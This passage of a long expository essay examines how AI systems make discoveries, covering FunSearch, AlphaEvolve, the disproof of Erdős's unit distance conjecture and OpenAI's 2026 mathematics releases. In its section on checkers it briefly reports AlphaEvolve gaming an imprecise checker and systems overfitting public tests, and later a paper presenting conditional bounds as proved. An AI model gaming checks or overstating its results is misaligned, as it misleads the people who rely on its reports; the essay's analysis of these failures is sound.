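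In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated to e3. Several moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. This sacrifice leaves White better with Black's pawn on h6, but White would be lost if the pawn were still on h7. Players know how to provoke a weakness and how to sacrifice a queen, but almost all of this plan's value comes from the way the two ideas interact.

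Schut and colleagues say that this concept combines elements known from other contexts in a new way. The plan counts as a recombination by the test used for the historical breakthroughs, because a chess player can state it using every term in its usual sense. But Schut and colleagues also warn that any description in words will resemble existing ideas. Nobody has fully explained what the puzzles for this concept have in common, so the concept may be new even if the individual plans are recombinations.

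A network that represents familiar concepts in one part may not represent them elsewhere. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different chess network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented ideas such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy, but in deeper layers the accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%.

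The experiment also counts against Judgment. These players knew the elements of the plans as well as anyone alive, but before studying AlphaZero's solutions they chose its move in only a quarter of the puzzles, which were unusually hard. The players could appreciate the ideas once they saw the continuations, whereas nobody can show a judge a reliable continuation of an untried research plan.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

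Language models can search with an exact checker too, by writing programs. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues presented in *Nature* in December 2023, used this method on the cap set problem. Take all the points whose eight coordinates are each 0, 1 or 2, which makes 3⁸ = 6,561 points. The problem is to choose as many as possible with no three on a line, where lines wrap around at the edges. FunSearch worked as follows:

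1. People wrote a program that goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one that doesn't complete a line. They left the function that sets the priorities for FunSearch to improve.
2. FunSearch took some of the best priority functions so far and put them in a prompt.
3. A language model wrote a new version.
4. The program ran with the new function, and a rule counted the points in the resulting set.
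5. Good functions went back into the pool, and the process repeated.

FunSearch found a set of 512 points, while the largest previously known had 496. This result is superhuman in the strongest sense, and anyone can verify the set by checking its triples of points.

FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, can change whole files with hundreds of lines of code, whereas FunSearch changed one function of up to 20 lines. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the new system also needs thousands of model outputs instead of millions. The user provides a starting program and a function that scores it. AlphaEvolve repeatedly picks a parent program and a few others as inspiration, asks a Gemini model for specific changes, applies them, and scores and stores the new program.

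AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables of numbers) using 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. The ordinary method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and using his method twice handles the 4 × 4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. For matrices with a million rows, applying AlphaEvolve's method repeatedly to smaller blocks takes about 19% fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

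In June 2025 Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic improved on this with a 48-multiplication method that doesn't need complex numbers. Abraham Waksman's 1970 method takes only 46, but it requires a × b to equal b × a. That isn't true of matrices, so his method can't be applied to blocks in the same way.

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known result on about 75% and beat it on about 20%. An open-source system, *CodeEvolve* (2025), has since matched or beaten AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

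### Familiar changes, unfamiliar programs

In these systems, each change could be ordinary even if the final program is not. Google DeepMind (2025) describes the changes behind the matrix result as "highly non-trivial" and says they took 15 mutations. The changes affected parts that machine-learning programmers often adjust, such as the optimizer, the initial weights and the loss function.

Suppose a program needs 15 changes in sequence, and each proposal has a one in 20 chance of containing the right next change. A model that had to make all 15 at once would succeed about once in 3 × 10¹⁹ attempts. If a checker identifies each good change and the system keeps it, the whole sequence takes about 300 proposals on average. The system can therefore reach a program that the model would almost never write in one attempt, even though no single step was improbable. This works only if each change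 raises the score by itself, or if the pool preserves programs that don't look promising yet. The plan with the bishop and the queen would be hard to find this way, because carrying out only half of it is worse than not starting it.

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, provide the best evidence on what kinds of changes these systems make to programs. They recorded 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve on mathematical and programming problems, and had a language model sort every change into nine types. The most common type was tuning numbers in the program. Changes to a program's overall structure were less common, but their odds of improving the score were 1.55 times as high as those of other changes. About 30% of the added lines were identical to code deleted earlier from the program's ancestors.

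The successful sequences of changes were short. On the mathematical problems, the best program was typically six changes away from the starting one, although each run had 100 rounds. When the researchers repeated the prompts behind 36 breakthroughs, the model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically scored about 76% as high as the originals. This suggests that many breakthroughs were within the model's ordinary range.

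Many of the accepted changes were also not very inventive. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of search runs on mathematical problems and used standard software to tune their numbers, with 24 evaluations per program. In 13 of 15 cases, this equaled or beat the best score of the whole run. It is therefore plausible that such programs arise through small, familiar changes. But they didn't measure how probable each change was under the model or study AlphaEvolve itself, and nobody has shown that every accepted change in AlphaEvolve's major results was familiar.

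### Sutton's argument about discovery

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks generative models lack a way to test their ideas. In his 2026 talk "AI Creativity and Discovery", he describes discovery as producing different options, testing them, and keeping what works. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* summarizes his argument that a generative model can imitate good work or produce something new at random, but can't identify the good new ideas without a test. A good new idea therefore "flickers away and is lost".

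Sutton limits this claim to "ordinary" generative AI, which doesn't evaluate its outputs as it runs. He credits AlphaGo, AlphaZero and Claude Code, among others, with true discovery. FunSearch fits his account well. Its language model didn't learn from the scores, and selection happened entirely outside the model. Without the checker, the same model would have produced the good priority functions, but they would not have been separated from the bad ones.

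Imitation may teach a language model some ability to evaluate ideas, because its training data contain reviews, corrections and failed attempts as well as finished work. But its judgments may not be good enough. In the tests by Si and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did little better than chance at judging untried ideas.

Another reply is that testing is useless without good variations to test. AlphaGo Zero could start from random moves because every game has a winner, so even bad play produces some information. But a random string of symbols almost never proves a theorem, so a system that began with such strings might never earn its first reward. Human data give the search a place to start. Sutton's argument therefore implies that a generative model needs a reliable way to select among its combinations, but it doesn't count against recombination itself.

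### What an exact checker guarantees

An exact checker makes no errors about the property it checks. If it confirms that a set has 512 points with no three on a line, then the set has that property, however many candidates the search tried and however strange the winning program looks. The same holds for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. More search can only help, because the winning score contains no error for the search to exploit.

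The property a checker tests can still be the wrong one. Terence Tao, who helped test AlphaEvolve on a large set of problems, gave an example on his blog in November 2025. One problem asked for an arrangement of points in which certain distances are equal. The checker accepted distances that agreed to high numerical precision, so AlphaEvolve put many of the points in almost the same place. This arrangement passed the check but didn't solve the problem. Tao recommended exact arithmetic and conservative scoring to prevent this.

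A test on a few examples has a similar weakness. Two of the four systems that Pelleriti and colleagues studied overfitted on at least 30% of the programming problems examined: their higher scores on the public tests didn't carry over to the hidden tests. On one problem, a system raised its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden tests. Stating the goal correctly can also take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions.

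A learned scorer adds a second kind of error. Even with the right goal, it overrates some outputs, and more search finds more of them. The success of AlphaGo, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve is therefore not evidence that a learned scorer would remain reliable under the same amount of search. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need manual experiments, because AlphaEvolve depends on automatic evaluation. But they let a language model grade qualities such as simplicity, so that part of the score comes from a learned scorer.

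AlphaGo's value network, a learned estimate that led to superhuman play, also depended on an exact checker. It learned from the results of games, and the rules of Go determined those results correctly even when play reached new kinds of positions. A model that scores research plans gets no comparable correction unless someone carries the plans out.

Even after millions of corrected games, a program can still have weaknesses. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, a superhuman Go program that learned mostly by playing itself. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although ordinary amateurs could beat the new program. It let KataGo build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded and captured the ring while KataGo still rated its position as winning. Connected stones and captures are among the first things a Go player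 learns, but rings like this are rare in normal games.

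## One AI result examined: the disproof of the unit distance conjecture

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve relied on a program that scored every attempt. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the famous unit distance conjecture by writing an ordinary proof, which people then checked. Mathematicians have traced the origins of the proof's ideas in unusual detail, so we can tell which parts are old and which are new.

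### Erdős's problem

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly distance 1 apart if we place n points in the plane. A row of points spaced 1 apart gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n.

Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. Suppose neighboring points are 1/√65 apart. Two points are then at distance 1 if one is a steps across and b steps up from the other, and a² + b² = 65. The pairs (1, 8) and (4, 7) work, as do versions with the numbers swapped or signs changed, so a point far from the edge has 16 partners. If we use 1,105 = 5 × 13 × 17 instead of 65 = 5 × 13, such a point has 32.

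The doubling comes from the Gaussian integers, which are the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Some primes split in this larger system. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Taking one factor from each pair gives (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i or (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i, which correspond to the two ways of writing 65 as a sum of two squares. Each additional prime that splits doubles the number of partners. But the primes get larger, and the grid has to be big enough for the longer steps, so the number of pairs grows only like

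n^(1 + c/log log n),

where c is a constant. Because log log n grows without limit, the extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero, though very slowly. With c = log 2, about the best this method can do, it is 0.13 for 10¹⁰⁰ points and still 0.05 for a number of points with a million digits.

Erdős conjectured that nobody could do much better than the grid, meaning that for any fixed δ > 0, no large set of n points would have n^(1+δ) unit distances. The best upper bound, which Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter proved in 1984, is proportional to n^(4/3), so the conjecture could have been wrong by a lot. But most experts believed it, partly because nobody had improved on the grid in nearly 80 years. Mathematicians had also proved that it holds for "most" other ways of measuring distance in the plane. Erdős offered $500 for a proof or a disproof.

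### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. The proof shows that for some fixed δ > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+δ) unit distances. OpenAI described the model as a general-purpose reasoning model that was neither trained specifically for mathematics nor targeted at this problem. The company had been testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems.

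Lijie Chen ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the proof, followed by outside mathematicians. Nine of the outside mathematicians published a simplified version with their individual reflections in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). They report that the model generated the mathematics in one shot, and that people then improved the presentation using Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. So people chose the problems, checked the result and polished the text, but the mathematical ideas came from the model.

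The announcement is weaker evidence about how often such a model succeeds. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine, points out that the result doesn't show all the times an AI has claimed to have a proof and been wrong.

### The construction

A simpler case shows the main trick. On the number line, the numbers a + b√2, with a and b whole, get arbitrarily close to each other. For example, 17 − 12√2 is only about 0.03 from 0. If we pair each number with its twin, a − b√2, and treat the pair as a point in the plane, the points form a lattice, a regular pattern with a minimum spacing. The number 17 − 12√2 becomes roughly (0.03, 33.97), which is far from (0, 0). Any bounded region contains only finitely many of these points. If we then drop the second coordinate, each point returns to its original number, so no two land in the same place.

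The proof does something similar with complex numbers, each of which is a point in the plane. A lattice point is now a list of f complex numbers, where f can be very large. The construction has three steps:

1. Find a lattice with many special points, meaning points whose coordinates all have size 1.
2. Cut out a window that contains the lattice points whose coordinates all have size at most R.
3. Keep only the first coordinate of each point in the window. This gives a set of points in the plane.

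Adding a special point to a lattice point well inside the window gives another lattice point in the window. The first coordinates of the two points differ by a complex number of size 1, so they are distance 1 apart in the plane. With M special points, every lattice point well inside the window therefore has M such partners.

The dimension matters because both the number of points and the number of partners can grow exponentially with f. If the window has 1,000^f points and each has 2^f partners, each of the n points has about n^0.1 partners, however large f is. The conjecture ruled out growth by a fixed power of n like this. There are also losses to overcome, since in high dimensions most of a window is close to its edge. With R = 72 and f = 100, only about 6% of the points are far enough inside.

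### Where the lattices come from

The lattices come from number fields, which are number systems formed by adding solutions of polynomial equations to the fractions. The degree of a field is the number of fractions needed to specify one of its elements, so the field of numbers a + b√2, where a and b are fractions, has degree 2. The proof uses fields of degree 2f called CM fields, whose elements each have f complex coordinates. An element with size 1 in one coordinate has size 1 in all of them.

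The special points come from primes that split. In the Gaussian integers, (2 + i)/(2 − i) = (3 + 4i)/5 has size 1 because its numerator and denominator are mirror images. In a field of degree 2f, a single prime can split into f mirror-image pairs. There are 2^f ways to choose one factor from each pair, so the number of special points from one prime can grow exponentially with f.

But the lattice might become too sparse as the degree grows. A field's discriminant measures this sparseness, and in many families of fields it grows faster than exponentially with the degree. In 1964 Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed how to build infinite towers of fields, each containing the one before, whose discriminants grow only exponentially. In their method, the tower is infinite if the group describing its symmetries has n generators and at most n²/4 relations among them. In the version by Alon and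 colleagues, the group has five generators, so the limit is 6.25 relations. It starts with five, and forcing the prime 101 to split completely adds at most one, so the tower is infinite.

Unique factorization can also fail in these fields, and then a product of chosen factors may not correspond to an actual number. The possible products fall into h classes, where h is the class number, and the ratio of any two products in the same class corresponds to an actual number. If there are N products, some class contains at least N/h of them, which gives at least N/h special points. Since h is no larger than the discriminant, it also grows at most exponentially, and the proof can make N grow faster than h by using enough factors.

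### The size of the improvement

Alon and colleagues use only the prime 101 but let its factors appear up to k times, which gives (k + 1)^f products instead of 2^f. They set k to about 7.6 × 10¹⁷, the smallest value for which the gains in their argument exceed the losses. The margin is therefore small, and the exponent is about 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸. By the formula for Erdős's grid, this construction has more unit distances than the grid only when log log n is above roughly 10³⁷. It still disproves the conjecture, which covers arbitrarily large n.

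The model's original proof was more complicated. It used many primes once each, and needed enough of them to split without the discriminants becoming too large. After reading it, Will Sawin, another of the nine, thought of using a single prime.

In *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, Sawin (2026) then raised the exponent to 1.014114 using 22 primes between 2 and 179. He used some primes that split only partially, allowed between 6 and 50 copies of their factors, and applied a sharper bound on the class number. By the same comparison, his version overtakes the grid when n has about 10²¹ digits. He also showed that this form of the argument can't give an exponent above about 1.243. In *A digestion of unit distance constructions*, Terence Tao (2026) gave the record on 3 July as about 1.0358.

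### Known and new ingredients

Alon and colleagues found earlier uses of most of the ingredients:

| Ingredient | Earlier work | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Many unit distances from primes that split | Erdős's grid, 1946 | Known |
| Counting size-1 elements in a fixed CM field | Several papers in number theory | Known |
| Infinite towers with controlled discriminants | Golod and Shafarevich | Known |
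| Towers in which chosen primes split completely | Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna | Known |
| High-dimensional lattices from such towers | Error-correcting codes and sphere packing | Known |
| Pigeonhole argument with classes of products | Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh, after a suggestion by Philippe Michel and Kannan Soundararajan | Known, for a different purpose |
| Letting the degree grow to get points in the plane | Growing degrees were familiar in other problems | New here |
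| Lemma turning size-1 lattice points into unit distances | None cited | New |
| Lemma producing many size-1 elements | Similar to the pigeonhole argument above | New in this form |

Even the new entries build on old ones. The unit distance proof extends a pigeonhole argument by Ellenberg and Venkatesh. They needed only one element from it, and the exact size of that element's denominator mattered. The new proof needs exponentially many elements, but the size of their denominators doesn't affect whether the conjecture is false. People had also built high-dimensional lattices from towers of fields before, but for problems that were already high-dimensional. It was unusual to use one to make a set of points in the plane.

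The disproof is a recombination by the test applied to the historical breakthroughs, because a number theorist in 2025 could have stated the construction with every term in its usual sense. It may still count as new if we compare whole techniques instead of individual terms. Tao reports that the mathematician Cosmin Pohoata has since called raising the degree "vertical amplification" and adding more primes "horizontal amplification". If the names catch on, a future list of techniques in the field will include an entry missing from a 2025 list.

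The model's paper did not properly credit this history. Wood says that readers would assume a person who left out these references had not known the earlier work, whereas the model was in some sense familiar with all of it. Victor Wang asks whether Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna expected an AI company to use their papers for a headline result.

### How original the nine mathematicians found it

Arul Shankar gives the model the most credit. He thinks the proof shows that current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. He identifies two departures from Erdős's approach. The first, keeping the primes fixed and varying the field, is familiar in some areas of number theory. The second, using a tower of fields with growing degree, is much less common, especially for a problem in a fixed number of dimensions. Noga Alon, who heard Erdős mention the problem many times in lectures,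 calls the solution an outstanding achievement and the construction elegant and clever. He notes that many excellent researchers had tried and failed to solve the problem.

Daniel Litt compares the disproof to a few other well-known problems that turned out to have short, clever solutions. It is the first autonomous AI result he finds exciting in itself, rather than as a sign of things to come. Jacob Tsimerman would accept it for any journal. He says nothing in the final solution is all that surprising, but adds that people are tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished. Wang points out that objects of increasing degree had already been decisive in other parts of mathematics, including some combinatorics.

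Wood calls the argument a beautiful application of number theory but doubts that it was beyond human reach. She believes that if the same experts had been assembled a month earlier to look for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the model's. If she is right, the result is superhuman in the strongest sense but is not evidence of superhuman ability.

The news surprised Thomas Bloom, but less so when he heard that the result was a counterexample, and even less when he saw that the construction was a natural, though highly non-trivial, generalization of Erdős's. The construction provides no powerful new geometric tools or unsuspected structural results, which a proof of the conjecture would probably have required. Bloom gives "a moderated yes" to whether people now understand discrete geometry better, since the result shows that number theory is more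 relevant to such problems than they had suspected.

Timothy Gowers misheard the news and spent an evening believing that the model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it was a disproof. A proof would have seemed to him to need a major new idea, but he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. He doesn't claim that this happened, and says he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess the disproof in detail.

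Gowers also describes a way to measure how hard a proof is to find, which he developed with colleagues. Suppose an expert could reconstruct the proof in time t after receiving hints that take k bits to write down. The difficulty is then roughly

2^k + t,

because someone without the hints could try all 2^k possibilities. Hints totaling 20 bits would mean about a million attempts, and 40 bits about a trillion. For the unit distance problem, he suggests that the hints might begin like this:

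1. Look for a counterexample.
2. Generalize the best known construction.
3. Try number fields of increasing degree, but keep the primes bounded.

Sawin suggested the third hint and thought an expert would probably still need more help after it. Gowers guesses that the full list of hints would be fairly short, because the literature already contained many of the ideas. He thinks Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related problem about the number of distinct distances would have needed a much longer list.

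By this measure, an important result can have a short list of hints. Gowers would have recommended the disproof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, "without any hesitation". He also expects AI will soon solve many problems that can't be dismissed so readily as easier than they had looked. But nobody has calculated k for either proof, so the comparison is an informed guess.

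### Why people had missed it

Bloom lists four conditions that a good mathematician would have had to meet to find the disproof: spend a lot of time on the problem, seriously try to disprove the conjecture, believe that other number fields were worth exploring, and know enough about towers of fields to see that suitable ones exist. If one mathematician in ten met each condition, and the conditions were independent, only one in 10,000 would meet all four. This fits the earlier argument that people are most likely to neglect combinations that cross research fields. Litt similarly concludes that specialization has caused mathematicians to miss some good results.

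Partial attempts were also discouraging. As Sawin explains in his reflection, the natural way to generalize the grid is to choose another field and take larger and larger windows in it. To leading order, this gives Erdős's bound for every field, so it gave no sign that the choice of field matters or that a higher degree would help.

Tao's rough calculation shows what goes wrong. Ignoring losses, each of the n points has about

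n^(log 2/log T)

partners, where T is the typical size of the primes. This is n^0.15 for primes around 100 and n^0.05 for primes around a million. In a fixed field, the only way to get a larger set is to add more primes, which have to be larger, so the advantage gradually disappears. If the degree grows instead, the set can get larger while the primes stay the same.

Tsimerman had come close when he briefly tried to build a counterexample from a varying family of fields, but he kept their degree bounded. He thought of letting the degree grow, but calls this "a very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and often fails. Even someone who understood the approach would face many choices, such as the size of the primes and of the window.

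This is evidence against Judgment as a guide to what to try. Tsimerman knew the relevant ideas and considered the crucial step, but he could not tell that it would work. Checking the finished proof was much easier. Litt says he quickly convinced himself it was correct, and Wang thinks people might have been less willing to check the details if the proof had been longer. But Wood warns that it will often be easier for an AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one.

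The model was more persistent. According to Shankar, most of its written reasoning consisted of attempts to construct a counterexample. It went through a wide range of ideas quickly, then worked methodically on the crucial one. At one point its reasoning raised the possibility that a field's enormous degree might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". Tsimerman suggests that AI may have an advantage here because it can explore difficult territory for longer without getting overwhelmed.

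The same parts can fail on related problems, even where one might expect them to work. Sawin tried to adapt the construction to the distinct distances problem, which asks how few different distances n points can have. Each suitable prime factor doubles the number of choices in the unit distance problem, but in the distinct distances problem a prime factor of size 101 improves the count by only about 1%, far too little to make up for the growth of the discriminants. He found a similar obstacle for unit distances in three dimensions.

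### A smaller step in between

There was also a less intimidating route. Tao describes a construction, found later with the help of Anthropic's Mythos model, that gives

n^(1 + c/log log log n)

unit distances. This lies between Erdős's result and OpenAI's. It uses fields generated by i and the square roots of many primes, so it doesn't need the towers of Golod and Shafarevich. Both the number of primes and the degree grow. Tao imagines an alternate history in which somebody found this construction first, as a fairly natural change to the grid, and somebody else later added the towers. The leap from Erdős to OpenAI could therefore have been two smaller steps.

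*Integral points on norm–one tori and the Erdős unit–distance exponent*, a paper hosted on Anthropic's website, also uses a tower of fields, but gets its special points from units, which are whole-number-like elements whose inverses are also whole-number-like. Its improvement over the grid is smaller, and the extra part of the exponent still shrinks to zero, so it refutes only a sharper form of the conjecture, which says that the grid is optimal up to the constant c.

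### A reported rediscovery by Gemini

In *Stellar Colosseum*, Lin, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) gave the problem to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. Their program has many copies of the model propose strategies and others look for flaws. Further copies combine random groups of proposals, with the criticisms attached. Once a strategy is definite enough, the program divides the proof into sections and has copies of the model write and check them. It stores useful lemmas and failed approaches for later rounds.

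After 15 rounds of exploration, the system produced a 22-page draft based on towers of number fields. Lin and colleagues say the system independently arrived at the central structure of OpenAI's solution. If so, models from more than one company could find the combination, just as Darwin and Wallace both came up with the idea of natural selection.

But Lin and colleagues ran the experiment after OpenAI's result was public, so they already knew that the conjecture was false and that a model could prove this. If the instructions hinted at any of this, they gave the model the first hint on Gowers's list. Lin and colleagues describe the draft as "pursuing" a bound above n and report no outside check of it. The draft could easily be wrong, since on a benchmark of 300 research-level theorems, an automated grader accepted only 54% of the proofs that the system wrote with the same model. The run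 is therefore better evidence that a second model could find the approach than that it could complete the proof.

### The sum-product conjecture

People soon applied the idea to another of Erdős's problems, the sum-product conjecture. In the set of whole numbers from 1 to 10, adding two members (or a member to itself) gives only 19 different sums, but multiplying them gives 42 different products. For the powers of 2 from 1 to 512, there are only 19 products but 55 sums. The conjecture is that the number of sums and the number of products can't both be well below the square of the set's size when the set is large. More precisely, for every c > 0, a large enough set A must have more than |A|^(2−c) sums or more than |A|^(2−c) products, where |A| is the number of members.

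By the end of May 2026, Bloom, Sawin and colleagues had disproved this conjecture in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*. They started from a known example, a set formed by multiplying every member of a short geometric progression, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, by every number in an interval. The progression limits the number of products, and the interval limits the number of sums. With whole numbers, these reductions are too small to disprove the conjecture, because the terms of a geometric progression spread out so quickly.

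Bloom and colleagues replaced the interval with a box of whole-number-like elements in a field of high degree d, and the progression with a set of units, which are packed much more densely than powers of 2. The resulting set A has at most |A|²/2^d products. Since |A| grows exponentially with d, dividing by 2^d saves a fixed power of |A|. The number of sums also stays small enough. A sketch of the calculation gives c = 0.00000087, which they say could easily be improved.

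They say the OpenAI counterexample inspired them to try number fields of large degree again, although their construction needed far less number theory. They used GPT-5.5 Pro as a sounding board early on, and it suggested a short argument that replaced a more complicated result about units. Otherwise, they describe the proof as almost entirely human. The machine's combination thus became a familiar idea that people could use in new combinations, as in Weitzman's model of growth.

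Others have continued in both directions. *More sum-product type counterexamples* (2026) extends the results to related problems. In *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026), an AI agent disproved the conjecture without human help, and the paper's human author verified the proofs. Humans had already disproved it, so this was a rediscovery. *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) uses similar number fields and credits its decisive new idea to GPT-5.6 Pro.

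The sum-product conjecture may still be true for whole numbers, the case that interested Erdős most. *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions* (2026) reports that constructions of this type can't disprove it if the field stays fixed. The growing degree that had discouraged Tsimerman is also essential here.

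## The AI mathematics of late 2026

The nine mathematicians who traced the ideas in the unit distance proof had only one fairly short argument to study. Since September 2026, AI systems have produced hundreds of further results, including some proofs that are too long for anyone to read. People know less about where the ideas in these proofs came from, and many of the proofs have not been confirmed by anyone outside the company.

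### Which results people have checked

On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium problems, each with a $1 million prize. The problem is whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote out its results in full in Lean. Hours before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster had posted about his own progress with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Their work built on a program that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started, so at least the rival approach had a clear human origin.

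OpenAI released hundreds of results at once on 6 October, and reports disagree about how many. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) counts 722 manuscripts in 372 families, each covering one problem or a few related ones. OpenAI withdrew three the next day, leaving 719. A machine-written summary attached to Roberts's *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* gives "more than 350" findings, which fits the number of families, and mentions corrections to some papers. Understanding AI gives 706 results, which may reflect later withdrawals or a different way of counting.

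None of the manuscripts had gone through peer review when Xie examined them in October. In a first pass over 38 families, Xie found a Lean proof of the main result for 19, though the pass covered only part of the formal material for two of these. Five more had Lean proofs of supporting results only, and 14 had none. The repository also reports formal proofs, which Xie did not check, for two results outside the 19.

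Xie read some of the Lean files but didn't run any of them. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compiled a random sample of 96 of OpenAI's 524 Lean projects to study their structure. That gives some reassurance about the files, but someone still has to confirm that each formal theorem matches the claim in its paper's title.

The results without Lean proofs are much less certain. One manuscript claims to settle a version of Hilbert's tenth problem by proving that no algorithm can decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. It relies on two other manuscripts from the release, and one of those relies on a preprint that the number theorist Jack Thorne posted in August. If each of these four works had a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all four are right would be about 66%.

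The finished papers can also leave out doubts. OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families. In the summary for one result, on whether numbers a fixed distance apart have an even or odd number of prime factors, the conclusion is conditional on several bounds. Xie found that the paper presents those bounds as proved.

The table shows how far people had checked the main results by the end of November.

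| Result | Announced | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes problem (OpenAI) | 8 September | Formal proof from OpenAI |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | 6 October | Formal proof from OpenAI; specialists have studied the argument |
| No Siegel zeros | 6 October | Specialists have reworked and shortened the proof |
| Unique Games Conjecture; Thompson's group F | 6 October | Formal proofs from OpenAI, which Xie did not run |
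| Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions | 6 October | Claimed only |
| Stronger Navier–Stokes result (Alpöge and Buckmaster) | 20 November | Claimed |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | Two independent groups confirmed the formal proof |
| Generalized Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | Claimed; the two groups' statement, as quoted in the press, names only the Riemann hypothesis |

### Xie's survey of 38 famous problems

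Ying Xie, of Kennesaw State University, tried to find out which ideas in the October release are new. For each of the 38 families, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 read the proof and usually picked out up to three devices, such as a lemma or a construction. It then looked for earlier versions of them in the literature. The survey uses four grades:

- **New:** The search found no precedent for the device, even though its parts are classical.
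- **New combination:** The ingredients are established, but the combination or application appears to be new.
- **Incremental:** The device refines or varies an established technique.
- **Unclear:** The available evidence doesn't support a definite grade.

The first definition allows a device to have classical parts, so a device graded "new" can still be a recombination in the sense used for the historical breakthroughs. Whether a device gets the first or second grade depends partly on how much detail we describe it in.

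The shortest of the famous proofs is a five-page argument that Thompson's group F is not amenable. F consists of certain ways of stretching some parts of the interval from 0 to 1 and squeezing others. A group is amenable if, for any finite collection of its elements, it has a finite subset that each of those elements barely changes. The integers, for example, are amenable under addition. Adding 1 to every member of {1, 2, …, 1,000} replaces only one number in the set. Ross Geoghegan asked in 1979 whether F is amenable.

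The proof assigns each part of a branching structure a "color", which is a point in an infinite-dimensional ball. Each part's color is f applied to the average of its D children's colors, where f is a continuous function from the ball to itself that moves every point by at least a distance δ. No such function exists for a finite-dimensional ball, but Yoav Benyamini and Yaki Sternfeld showed in 1983 that one exists in infinite dimensions.

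Let m be the average color of D siblings. If F were amenable, m would usually be close to the average color of each sibling's children. Applying f to those averages gives the siblings' own colors, whose average is m, so f(m) would have to be close to m. But f moves every point by at least δ. More precisely, the proof shows that

δ² ≤ L² × (4/D + 4(1 − 1/D)η),

where L is the most that f can stretch a distance and η measures how much the finite set changes. If δ = 0.5, L = 10 and D = 3,200, for example, η must be at least about 0.0003. In an amenable group, η could be as small as we like.

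Xie graded the central device "new use; leaning new". The search found no earlier use of the 1983 theorem on this problem, though in 2013 Justin Moore had reformulated the question in terms of simpler tree colorings. If the proof is right, the main outside result it uses had been available for more than 40 years.

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture gets the grade "new" without qualification. The conjecture is about puzzles in which each rule links two variables, so that the value of one determines the value of the other. A puzzle whose rules can all hold at once is easy, because we can guess one value and follow the rules from there. But according to the conjecture, it is very hard in general to distinguish puzzles where 99% of the rules can hold from puzzles where only 1% can. OpenAI's proof turns 3SAT, a standard hard problem, into such puzzles.

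The proof's main device hides each answer in a much larger space. An honest player recovers the answer using a nonlinear rule. Random noise rarely changes the result, but it disrupts strategies that depend on many linear features at once. Boaz Barak, Pravesh Kothari and David Steurer had proposed more complicated tests for this purpose in 2018 but could not fit them together. The new proof keeps the simple test and changes the noise, so an existing theorem applies unchanged. The device combines binary vector spaces, quadratic functions and random noise, all of which specialists already knew well.

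The model also did more here than assemble parts it was given. According to the summary of its reasoning, the conjecture came up as a subgoal while the model was working on a different prompt.

The only family that Xie grades "incremental" is about fluid flows that can carry out any computation. The construction starts with a smooth flow U that moves a marked particle according to the steps of a program. It then defines the external force as

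f = ∂U/∂t + (U · ∇)U − νΔU,

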